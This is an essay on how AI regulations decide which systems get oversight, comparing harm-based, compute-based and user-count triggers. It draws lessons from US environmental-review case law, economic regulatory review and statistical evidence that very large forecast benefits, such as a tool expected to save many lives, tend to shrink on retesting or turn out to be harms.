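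The thresholds are still based on concern about harm. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe them as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out potentially dangerous models, and warn that developers can improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in training computation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in September 2024, he questioned whether a rule should rest on a model's cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a computation threshold.

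Another weakness of using training computation in a rule about the size of effects is that it may indicate what a model could do but reveals little about what a particular deployment will do. A specialized diagnostic tool trained with far less computation than the European threshold could save a hundred lives a year, while a model above the threshold might be used only to write advertisements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure, as well as update the threshold, when technology changes.

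The number of people who use a system is a closer measure of its effect. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and greatly affects the EU market, either "due to their reach" or because of negative effects on matters such as public health and safety. Because reach and negative effects are alternatives, the wording could include a model that was significant only because millions of people found it useful. But the Act is still defining a kind of risk, and Recital 110 gives only bad outcomes as examples, such as major accidents and the spread of illegal content. The recital also explains that systemic risks grow with a model's abilities and reach, so reach seems to matter mainly because it multiplies harm.

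The Commission can also place a model below the computation threshold in the systemic-risk category, partly on the basis of how many businesses and individuals use it. A model can therefore enter the category because of what it can do or how many people use it. The developer can later ask for a reassessment, but to leave the category, the model must no longer present systemic risks, according to the AI Act Service Desk's page.

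The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a simpler rule. It counts a platform or search engine as "very large" once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU. Wikipedia is on the list along with the big social networks, though few people would call it one of the most harmful websites. An effect, good or bad, that is too small to notice in one person can be large across 45 million. Since the omnibus, the Commission also supervises AI systems that qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or are embedded in them. The European Union's reasons include the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

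Counting users misses systems that have great effects but few users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) discusses AI that companies use only internally, for example to speed up AI research. Such a system can shape every product the company later releases. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Research can produce some of the largest benefits AI might bring, so a rule based on the size of an impact would have little reason to exempt it.

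### What regulators look for once a rule applies

The table below compares each trigger with the duties that follow it.

| Rule | What counts toward the trigger | Main duties afterwards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Effects on rights, health, safety or access to services | Testing, impact assessment including expected benefit, monitoring, appeals | In force |
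| Canada's directive | Impact on people and ecosystems, and whether it is reversible | Review, explanation, human involvement | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Significant effect on, or danger to, life, safety or rights | Risk management, explanation, human oversight | In force since January |
| EU high-risk list | Risk of harm, with benefit probably counting against listing | Risk management, conformity assessment | Applies from December 2027 |
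| EU systemic-risk rules | Training computation, abilities or reach | Model evaluation, reducing systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applying since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training computation | Risk summaries, incident reports | In force since January |
| EU rules for very large platforms | Number of users | Risk assessment, mitigation, audits | In force |

The rules that determine which AI systems receive oversight are already more neutral between good and bad effects than the phrase "risk-based regulation" suggests. Only the EU's high-risk list clearly requires a finding of harm before oversight begins. The American, Canadian and Korean rules use words that can cover good effects, and the remaining three rules depend on the amount of computation or the number of users. None of these rules is fully neutral, however, because they don't measure the size of an expected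 benefit, and officials may read words like "impact" as meaning harm.

Apart from M-25-21, the duties these rules impose on regulators and companies mainly concern harms, rights and safety. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must report serious incidents within 15 days under SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's law. But if a system that was supposed to save a hundred lives saves none, there may be no incident to report.

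Governments mostly pursue the benefits of AI through policies other than oversight. Schwab and colleagues, who limited their study of 20 jurisdictions to rules about risk, note that many governments try to secure these benefits through access to computing power, training and industrial strategy. M-25-21 includes measures to promote benefits and to manage risks. Large agencies must publish strategies that list their "most impactful" uses of AI and explain how they will remove barriers to adoption. Separately, agencies must identify their high-impact uses and test them. The veterans' system could appear on both lists, and officials promoting its adoption would have strong reason to trust the forecast that officials testing it were supposed to examine.

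Lawmakers who wanted to check large benefits could therefore keep many of their existing triggers and change the duties that follow. They could require whoever deploys a system to state the expected benefit in advance, measure the actual benefit afterwards and publish the difference. US federal agencies already have to state the expected benefit and, for high-impact systems, do some of the measurement. M-25-21 does not require them to publish the difference.

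## Environmental and economic reviews that have ignored whether an effect is good or bad

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires US federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" before any major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Congress did not specify whether the effect had to be bad. Agencies, judges and campaigners have argued about this ever since, so there is a long record of what happens when a large good effect might be enough to require scrutiny.

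Under NEPA, once officials have properly considered a project's environmental effects, they may build, fund or approve it even if the effects are terrible. The law therefore separates the decision to examine a project from the decision to allow it. A trigger for AI oversight that ignored whether an effect was good or bad would do the same.

### Three levels of review

*NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) describes three levels of environmental review. An agency can decide in advance that a type of action, such as renewing a lease or putting up signs in a national park, normally has no significant effect. These "categorical exclusions" need very little analysis. When the effects of a project are unknown, as they might be for a small visitor centre, officials write an environmental assessment. The review ends there unless they find a significant impact, in which case they must write an environmental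 impact statement, as they typically do for highways and large energy projects.

Smith (2012), in *The Good, the Bad and the Significant*, cites government estimates from 2003 that a full environmental impact statement costs $250,000 to $2 million and takes one to six years, while an environmental assessment costs $5,000 to $200,000 and takes a few weeks to 18 months. If a large benefit counts as "significant", the need for a full statement can add years to a project.

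In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued the regulations that agencies used to judge significance for most of the law's history. Under the first of the regulations' ten factors for judging intensity, an effect could be significant even if the agency believed "that on balance the effect will be beneficial".

People read this in two ways. On the broad reading, a large enough effect could require a full statement even if it was purely good. On the narrow reading, it only stopped agencies from using benefits to excuse harms. Smith, who worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, prefers the narrow reading. She points out that the regulations stopped agencies from starting harmful actions before the review was over, but not beneficial ones.

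Another of the ten factors was the degree to which possible effects were "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks". This comes close to counting the spread of possible effects. A regulator who applied it to AI would be more likely to examine case B, the new diagnostic tool with thin evidence, than case A, the well-tested triage tool. The scoring in the Special Competitive Studies Project's 2023 framework can have the opposite result.

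### Three lawsuits over supposed benefits

In 1973, homeowners in Houston tried to stop the federal housing department from supporting a 272-unit apartment complex for low- and moderate-income people. The department had looked only for adverse effects, and the homeowners argued that it should have considered beneficial ones too. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, thought this argument raised serious questions, because Congress had been concerned with both kinds of effect. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, *Hiram Clarke Civic Club v. Lynn* (1973), goes further and reports that the department's practice did not comply with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). But the homeowners lost, because the trial judge had held a full hearing and found that the apartments would not significantly affect the environment.

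The Fifth Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Marsh* (1981) concerned the 253-mile Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in Mississippi and Alabama. The Army Corps of Engineers changed its plans after writing an impact statement in 1971. By 1976 it expected 28 million tons of barge traffic in the first year instead of 8 million, and planned to use 105,000 acres of land instead of 70,000. The trial judge had accepted the extra land partly because the Corps had acquired some of it to reduce environmental damage.

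The appeals court disagreed, holding that an impact statement must discuss a beneficial impact "so long as it is significant", and that the size of the impact mattered, not what the Corps had intended. The plaintiffs' expert believed that the Corps would use part of the new land to dump material dug out of the channel, and one of the Corps' memos supported this. Anyone who accepted that the land was for environmental protection would have had no reason to ask about dumping. However, the court did not have to decide whether a good effect could require a statement by itself, because the plaintiffs also alleged plenty of harm and the case was about updating an existing statement.

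The Sixth Circuit considered that question in *Friends of Fiery Gizzard v. Farmers Home Administration* (1995). Tracy City, Tennessee, got most of its water from an abandoned coal mine. The town ran short in droughts, and sediment fouled the water. The Farmers Home Administration, a federal agency that funded rural projects, warned that a further collapse of the mine could be catastrophic. In 1989 a court ordered the town to find a long-term solution.

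It first considered a dam on Sewanee Creek, but abandoned the site after the Environmental Protection Agency found that the project would harm the aquatic ecosystem. It then chose Big Fiery Gizzard Creek, half a mile above a state-managed nature area. In a 23-page environmental assessment, the Farmers Home Administration found no significant adverse impacts and predicted a "positive impact" on residents, who would have a dependable, sanitary water supply.

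Environmental groups opposing the dam argued that this prediction of a positive effect on the human environment meant the plain language of NEPA required a full statement. The district court and the Sixth Circuit both rejected the argument, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of Fiery Gizzard v. Farmers Home Administration* (1995). The appeals judges noted that the 1978 regulations defined intensity as "the severity of impact", and that people speak of severe harms but not of severe benefits. They saw no sense in making people wait for clean water while an agency wrote about its benefits. They also thought it would be odd if an agency that predicted a benefit had to do more work than one that made the same assessment but predicted no benefit.

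These are good arguments in the case of Tracy City. Nobody doubted that a treatment plant would provide better water than an old mine, so P1, the premise that people often misjudge large benefits, hardly applied. A state task force and several federal agencies, as well as the Farmers Home Administration, had also already examined the dam closely. The arguments are weaker for a new diagnostic tool whose benefit is only a forecast. If its developer predicts that it will save a hundred lives instead of one, more depends on whether the prediction is right, so it isn't odd to check it more carefully. Even a dam that promises clean water can cause harm, as the town found at Sewanee Creek.

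The Sixth Circuit rejected the claim that benefits alone could require a full statement. But an agency that expects significant harms must write one, however large the benefits it has to balance against them.

Smith disputes the common description of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as split. She counts more than thirty federal cases since 1972 in which beneficial effects came up, and only the Tracy City case directly decided whether a significant benefit requires a full statement when there is no significant harm. The Sixth Circuit treated the Houston court's remarks as dictum, a comment that doesn't bind later judges. On Smith's account, the broad reading of NEPA never won a case in an appeals court.

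The plaintiffs in Houston and Tennessee seem to have wanted a review for reasons other than checking whether a benefit was real. The homeowners had already opposed the apartments at local zoning boards, and the Tennessee groups had criticised the dam's environmental assessment at length. A neutral trigger, which applies to good and bad effects alike, gave them another argument for review. AI regulators should expect similar demands, for example from a company that wants a lengthy review of a competitor's promising product.

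### The 2024 rule and its ban on netting

The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions Phase 2* (2024) briefly settled whether beneficial effects could count as significant. Under this rule, only adverse effects could, so a project with large benefits and no significant harms did not need a full environmental impact statement.

Supporters had told the Council that this would save agencies money on unnecessary statements and speed up reviews. Opponents answered that NEPA itself does not distinguish between good and bad effects. They also feared that agencies would skip full statements because of unsupported claims that a project would be beneficial, or because its stated purpose was good. Without a statement, the public would have less opportunity to comment and point out harms that officials had missed. One opponent added that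 almost every environmentally significant project does some potentially significant harm.

If that opponent is right, the choice of trigger matters less than it seems, because nearly every large project will cause a harm big enough to set off a harm-only trigger. But a harm can do so only if someone has noticed it. Smith makes the same point about projects that agencies believe are purely good, since nobody can know this until someone has considered all the effects. Clearing land to help animals that need open country hurts those that need forest, and a new reservoir favours still-water fish over river fish.

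NEPA addresses this problem through the environmental assessment. Unless a categorical exclusion applies, officials assess a major project even when they expect it to do only good, and they prepare a full statement if they find a significant harm. Both sides in the court dispute therefore accepted that someone should examine beneficial projects, and they disagreed mostly about how closely. A harm-only trigger for AI would go further, because it might not require even a 23-page assessment of a promising system.

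The Council on Environmental Quality thought its ban on netting was especially important now that only harms could be significant. Officials had to judge each effect separately, so they could not offset dirtier water with cleaner air, or harm to one species with a benefit to another, and conclude that the project as a whole had no significant effect. The Council added that its regulations had never allowed this.

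Officials could, however, consider how a single effect changed over time. Work to restore a habitat might disturb a species for a season but help it for decades, and they could take both into account. But if the work might wipe out the species in the area, the agency could not rely on long-term improvements to the habitat to call the effect insignificant.

A ban of this kind depends on what counts as one effect. The stroke system from the first section saves 1,000 people a year and kills 900 others. Officials might see only the net gain if they treat "effect on patients' health" as a single effect. But if they assess the two groups of patients separately, as they would two species, the 900 deaths count in full. A similar ban for AI would need to specify that benefits to some people can't cancel harms to others.

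The Council made only the trigger for a full statement depend on harm. An agency that had to write one still had to discuss all reasonably foreseeable effects, good and bad. Most of the AI rules discussed earlier do the reverse, with a fairly neutral trigger and duties that mainly concern harm.

### What agencies have to do now

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had issued binding regulations. The Council removed all of its regulations, including the 2024 rule, in an interim rule the following month. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on January 8, 2026, without changing the interim rule, after about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters. The Council removed the regulations because it lacked the authority to bind other agencies without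 the 1977 order, not because it had judged whether benefits should count.

NEPA itself still requires a full statement for major actions "significantly affecting" the environment. If an action has no foreseeable significant effects, or officials don't know whether its effects are significant, they must write an assessment unless a categorical exclusion applies. Each agency now sets the details, and many, including the departments of Energy, Defense, the Interior and Transportation, issued new procedures or guidance in mid-2025.

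The Council had advised agencies to use its 2020 regulations as a starting point. Those regulations directed officials to consider "both beneficial and adverse effects" when judging the degree of an effect, as do the Energy Department's new procedures. This wording again leaves unclear whether a purely good effect can require a full statement. The explicit ban on netting is also gone, although the Sixth Circuit's ruling against netting still stands.

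Judges are now less likely to resolve such questions. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" in NEPA cases. An analysis published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers predicted far fewer full environmental impact statements, because the deference extends to an agency's finding that a project has no significant impact. Opponents of the 2024 rule feared that agencies would rely on unsupported claims of benefit, and those claims will now be harder to challenge in court.

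### Madrid's ring road

European judges have been firmer about claims of benefit. EU law requires an assessment before authorities approve projects "likely to have significant effects on the environment", which is about as neutral as the American wording. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered Madrid's plan to rebuild almost all of its urban ring road, the M-30, and put parts of it underground.

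The city said that the scheme would reduce congestion and accidents without increasing the road's capacity. It divided the work into 15 projects, only one of which exceeded the five-kilometre threshold for an assessment under regional rules. It also argued that the projects were expected to benefit the environment. The court held in paragraph 41 of its judgment that the expected benefit was "not relevant in determining whether it is necessary" to assess them.

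By some estimates, the finished scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%. The court ruled that authorities must consider the effects of using a road as well as those of building it, and that a city can't avoid an assessment by splitting one large project into small ones. It left the Spanish court to decide whether these projects needed an assessment.

Under the ruling, a project's promised benefits don't exempt it from assessment. The ruling doesn't establish that a large benefit is enough to require one, and parts of the directive still depended on harm, such as the category for changes to existing projects that might have "significant adverse effects". A rule like the one in this ruling would still be useful for AI, because it would stop the European Commission from treating an untested benefit as a reason to keep a use off the AI Act's high-risk list.

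### A $100 million threshold for benefits, costs or transfers

The clearest working example of a sign-neutral trigger is an economic one, in Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order requires American agencies to do a detailed analysis of any regulation with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, whether that effect consists of benefits, costs or transfers (payments that move money from one group to another).

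Suppose an agency wants to charge companies $120 million a year in user fees for inspections that taxpayers now fund. The companies lose $120 million and the taxpayers gain the same amount, so the net effect is roughly zero, but the regulation is over the threshold. So is a regulation with $150 million in benefits and $140 million in costs, even though netting would leave only $10 million. A regulation expected to bring $100 million in health benefits at almost no cost would qualify too. (The order also has a harm-based trigger, which covers regulations that would materially damage such things as jobs, the environment or public health.)

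The agency must then estimate the benefits and costs, in money where it can, and compare the regulation with reasonable alternatives. It sends the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, whose staff can question the figures and return the regulation for more work. An agency that claims its regulation will save a hundred lives a year therefore has to defend that number to people outside the agency. Under M-25-21, by contrast, a colleague in the same agency can review an AI system's expected benefit.

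A fixed sum is simple, but it loses value over time. American prices roughly doubled between 1993 and 2023, when an order by President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million and provided for regular adjustments as the economy grew. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, restoring the $100 million threshold. Neither change affected the equal treatment of benefits and costs, which has survived under presidents of both parties.

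Size can trigger economic review more easily than it could trigger AI oversight, because agencies usually have economists and can express many effects in dollars. But an agency could avoid the detailed analysis by keeping its estimate just below $100 million, although the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs can overrule the agency on whether a regulation is significant.

### Did the neutral trigger cause the delays?

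Environmental reviews in the United States can be slow. The Council on Environmental Quality found that full statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years from the official start of the review to the final decision, with a median of three and a half. But full statements are rare. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported an estimate that they made up less than 1% of NEPA reviews, while categorical exclusions made up about 95%.

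Some of the slow reviews concerned projects with large expected benefits. *Does Environmental Review Worsen the Wildfire Crisis?* (Edwards and Sutherland, 2022) examined US Forest Service projects that reduce the fuel for wildfires. When a planned burn needed a full environmental impact statement, it began an average of 7.2 years after the review started, and a wildfire could destroy the forest in that time. The figure includes delays after the review ended, such as waiting for suitable weather. The study was for the Property and Environment Research Center, which favours market-based conservation.

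Cape Wind would have been the first offshore wind farm in the United States. Its developer applied to build it near Cape Cod in 2001, won federal approval in 2010 and gave up in 2017 after many lawsuits and the loss of its main customers. While the first review was under way, Bisbee (2004) argued that reviewers should give much more weight to the emissions the wind farm would prevent, and that local people's dislike of the view should not overshadow benefits to the whole region.

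A rule triggered only by harm would probably have required a review in both examples. Planned burns produce smoke and can get out of control, and critics of Cape Wind worried about birds, boats and the view. Smith's survey of court cases found only one appeals court decision in forty years that depended on whether benefits alone require a full statement, and the agency won. If that count is right, lost lawsuits over the neutral wording can't have caused much of the delay.

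The size of the duty is a better explanation. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said overly demanding judges had made agencies so afraid of lawsuits that they took ever longer to write ever longer statements. The statement in that case, for a railway in Utah, was more than 3,600 pages long. In the Tracy City case, the Sixth Circuit quoted another court's description of full statements as "the kiss of death to many a federal project". By contrast, the Sixth Circuit described assessments as a way for agencies to concentrate limited resources on important actions.

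Economic review has a more clearly neutral trigger than NEPA and a much shorter time limit. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs normally has 90 days to review a rule. *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (Copeland, 2013) found that reviews took about 50 days on average from 1994 to 2011, but 140 days in the first half of 2013. These figures exclude the months or years that agencies spend on analysis beforehand, so they aren't exactly comparable with NEPA's. But they suggest that a regulator can examine large benefits and large costs alike without delaying everything for years.

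The neutral wording may have had drawbacks that don't appear in court records. Some agencies may have written full statements for harmless projects to be safe. Smith thinks others may have played down benefits in their assessments, fearing that a "significant" benefit would oblige them to write a full statement. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants scrutiny to depend on the size of an impact. If a large expected benefit leads to years of paperwork, a company will have a strong incentive to describe its AI system to the regulator as a modest improvement, even if it tells investors to expect much more. A short first check would give it much less reason to do so.

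When Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to make reviews faster, it mostly changed what a review requires, setting page limits and deadlines of normally one year for an assessment and two for a full statement. It kept the neutral phrase "significantly affecting".

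## Why very large estimated benefits often shrink and sometimes turn out to be harms

The agencies and judges who argued about environmental review had little evidence on how often promised benefits come true. Medicine and online business have far more, because researchers in both fields often retest a claim on many more people. Their results bear directly on P1, the premise that developers and regulators often misjudge large expected benefits and sometimes mistake harms for benefits. A benefit shrinks when better evidence shows it to be smaller than people first thought, and reverses when that evidence shows it was a harm.

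### Sign errors and exaggeration in noisy studies

Any study's estimate combines the true effect with luck. Researchers tend to publish results that are statistically significant, which usually means that luck alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows that when a study is noisy and the true effect is small, the significant estimates are much too large and sometimes in the wrong direction.

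In one of their examples, a study of the 2012 American presidential election reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between parts of the menstrual cycle. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, was 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin thought a true difference of 2 points was at the upper end of what was plausible, partly because Barack Obama's support in polls varied by only 7 points during the campaign.

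Suppose the true difference is 2 points. With a standard error of 8.1 points, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 8.1 ≈ 16 points from zero. If a thousand teams ran the same study, about 43 would find a significant difference in the right direction and about 14 would find one in the wrong direction. So 14 of the 57 significant results, or roughly 24%, would be sign errors. All 57 would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of about eight or more. The average factor, which Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration ratio, is 9.7.

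A team with one of these results couldn't detect the problem from its own data, because 17 points looks like a strong finding. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend estimating the likely size of an effect from outside evidence. A large sample doesn't always prevent the problem. In a survey of nearly 3,000 people, attractive parents seemed 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. If the true difference were 1 point, which is generous given other research on birth ratios, a statistically significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

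Exaggerated estimates and estimates with the wrong sign are both less of a problem in studies with a better chance of detecting the effect. Public health researchers commonly design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. If they are right about its size, a statistically significant result will almost never have the wrong sign and will exaggerate the effect by only about 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when the chance of detection falls below 50%, and sign errors when it falls below 10%.

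*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures of sign error and exaggeration don't help people design or interpret studies, and recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. Regulators could, for example, ask a developer to show that a diagnostic tool saves at least 20 lives a year, which is harder than showing that it saves any.

### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

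Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic tools, each of which would save 100 lives a year. Each tool is tested in a separate, independent trial that is equally likely to estimate 50 or 150 lives saved, so each estimate is right on average. The hospital buys the tool with the higher estimate. At least one trial gives 150 three-quarters of the time, so the estimate for the tool it buys averages 125, although the tool would save 100.

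The gap grows with the number of options. The table below uses Smith and Winkler's results, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Every tool actually saves 100 lives, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 lives.

| Tools compared | Average estimate for the chosen tool | Lives it really saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
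| 2 | 156 | 100 |
| 3 | 185 | 100 |
| 5 | 216 | 100 |
| 10 | 254 | 100 |

The general proof compares the chosen tool with the tool that is truly best. The chosen tool's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best tool's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen tool's overestimate averages zero or more.

The overestimate is largest when the tools are identical. If three tools truly differ in steps of one standard deviation, the hospital will pick the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. (Smith and Winkler originally published 0.22 for this case and corrected it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).) Shared errors also reduce the overestimate, because choosing between two estimates that are always too high or too low together adds no bias.

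An AI system may go through several rounds of selection for its apparent benefits. A developer picks its most promising prototype, a hospital picks the most impressive product on the market, and a regulator with a size threshold then picks the largest forecasts. The regulator should expect many of the forecast benefits above the threshold to turn out smaller. A regulator who picks the largest expected harms will overestimate those too, but companies rarely choose products for being harmful, so forecasts of harm go through fewer rounds of selection.

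Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what people would have expected beforehand. Suppose earlier hospital AI tools saved an average of 20 lives a year, with a standard deviation of 40, and the estimates of 100 lives for cases A and B came directly from each tool's own trials. For B, the new diagnostic tool with little evidence, the trial result gets a weight of 40² / (40² + 100²) ≈ 0.14, so the revised estimate is 20 + 0.14 × (100 − 20), or about 31 lives. For A, the well-tested triage tool, the weight is 0.39 and the revised estimate is about 51 lives.

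Ben-Haim asks where the prior expectations in this remedy come from. A regulator can look up how earlier drugs performed, but there may be no comparable record for a new type of AI system.

### Very large effects in medicine

*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) examined 85,002 sets of results from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of reviews of medical trials. The study counted an effect as very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of at least 5, meaning the odds of an outcome such as recovery were at least five times as high in one group of patients as in the other. It included very large harms as well as benefits, as Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012) explains.

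The first published trial had a very large effect in 9.7% of the sets, and a later trial did in another 6.1%. Most of these trials were tiny. In the typical first trial, only 18 patients had the outcome being measured. Pereira and his colleagues found that in analyses that included other trials, 90% of the very large effects from first trials became smaller, as did 98% of those from later trials. For first trials, the median odds ratio was 11.88 before the other trials were added and 4.20 afterwards. For later trials, it dropped from 10.02 to 2.60.

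The typical effect shrank a great deal but was still large, with an odds ratio of 4.20. The researchers closely studied 500 topics with a very large effect. After they added other trials, the effect remained very large in 46 topics, none of which concerned mortality. In the whole database, they found only one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival, a machine that adds oxygen to newborns' blood outside the body.

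Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues, in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, looked only at very large effects that researchers had followed up with a big trial, of which there were just 44. The big trial found a smaller effect in 43 cases, and in 19 it found no significant effect in the same direction. But when the evidence in the first trial had been very strong, with a probability below 0.1% that luck alone would produce it, the big trial confirmed 19 of 21 effects.

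More ordinary estimates tend to shrink less. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that smaller trials published before the first very large one exaggerated effects on the main outcome by only about 5%, measured in odds ratios. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes*, which covers a period when researchers were working in a hurry, found an equivalent figure of about 19%.

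These studies measured effects relative to what would have happened anyway, whereas a trigger based on lives saved measures the total. A hospital group that treats 100,000 seriously ill patients a year could save a hundred lives by reducing their risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. The effect on each patient would be modest, and the medical evidence gives less reason to doubt it than to doubt a claim that a tool will halve deaths. A regulator should therefore ask whether a large forecast comes from a large effect on each person or a small effect on many people.

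### Trials that stopped early because they were going well

Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the treatment seems to work so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that addressed the same questions and did not stop early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare.

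The trials that stopped early made treatments look much better than the other trials did. If the other trials showed that a treatment reduced the risk of a bad outcome by 20%, those that stopped early would on average show a 43% reduction. If the other trials showed no benefit, those that stopped early would on average show a 29% reduction. The difference was greatest when fewer than 500 patients had the outcome. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together did not find a significant benefit.

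Several statisticians objected strongly. In a letter to the journal, Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) argued that trials stop early because their results are unusually good, so leaving them out of the comparison group guarantees a difference. Bassler's team replied that trials that stopped early still exaggerated benefits when compared with all trials, including those that stopped early. On that comparison, a true 20% reduction would look like about 32%. The critics are right that the 43% figure probably overstates the problem, but both sides accepted that some exaggeration occurs.

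A company that launches an AI system nationwide after a spectacular first month is doing something similar. The first month's results may justify the launch, but the second month's will probably be worse.

### Drugs that steadied the heart and raised deaths

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden deaths, and the drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested whether patients who took the drugs lived longer. The investigators enrolled only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave each a drug or a placebo.

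After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Most of the extra deaths came from the irregular heart rhythms that doctors had wanted to prevent. The investigators stopped giving patients these drugs and could not explain why they were so dangerous.

The extra beats were a surrogate measure for survival. They were measured correctly, and the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) accepts that the drugs may suppress them effectively at first. A study of a million heartbeat recordings would only have made doctors more confident in a treatment that was killing people, because a larger sample reduces errors due to chance but doesn't correct for measuring the wrong thing. Regulators still sometimes have good reasons to rely on surrogates,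 as when they grant promising drugs accelerated approval.

Surrogates may also help explain the very large effects in medicine, because it is often easier to change a laboratory measurement than to keep a patient alive. Pereira and his colleagues found that about 10% of topics with very large effects concerned laboratory measures of success, compared with 3.2% of other topics.

### Surprisingly good results online

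Companies such as Microsoft run A/B tests, in which they randomly show some users a new version of a website and others the old one. People who run many of these tests often cite Twyman's law, "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". Ron Kohavi, who worked on such experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, writes in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* that he invoked the law many times when colleagues showed him extreme results, and that in about nine cases out of ten they found a problem that invalidated the result.

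In 2023, for example, three marketing researchers reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements increased clicks by 55%, based on a test covering 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the test on three large websites with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. They calculate that detecting even a 2% improvement on the original site would have required more than 500,000 users in each group.

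People with experience of such tests expected this. Before the new results were available, Kohavi's team asked practitioners to predict the effect. The 87 who had worked on more than ten tests predicted 0.87% on average, and the highest guess was 8.2%. Their experience gave them the kind of prior expectation that Smith and Winkler recommend.

Twyman's law also applies to bad news. When the foundation behind Wikipedia rounded the corners of its donation box, the change seemed to reduce donations by 15%. Staff thought this was implausible and consulted a statistician, who found that a software bug had unbalanced the groups.

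A bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave people very poor search results but raised two of the company's main measures of progress. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because users had to search again and the advertisements looked more useful than the results. The team concluded that Bing should instead reward changes that bring people back more often.

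Data leakage is a common reason machine-learning results are exaggerated. It happens when a model has access during training or testing to information it won't have in real use. Suppose a developer builds a model to predict which patients have a serious infection, and the patient records include antibiotic prescriptions. The model will look very accurate in tests, because doctors prescribe antibiotics once they suspect an infection. But it may be nearly useless to a hospital that wants a warning before any doctor suspects one. Testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal the problem.

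### More code than software

AI's effect on programming shows how a large, real gain can shrink before it reaches the people it is meant to help. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

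The most advanced set of tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. In four app marketplaces, they also found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

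The 180% figure may be accurate for commits, but even with no statistical error, using it to forecast releases would overstate the increase by a factor of six. The 30% increase in releases is still a substantial benefit, and the study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where the gains may differ.

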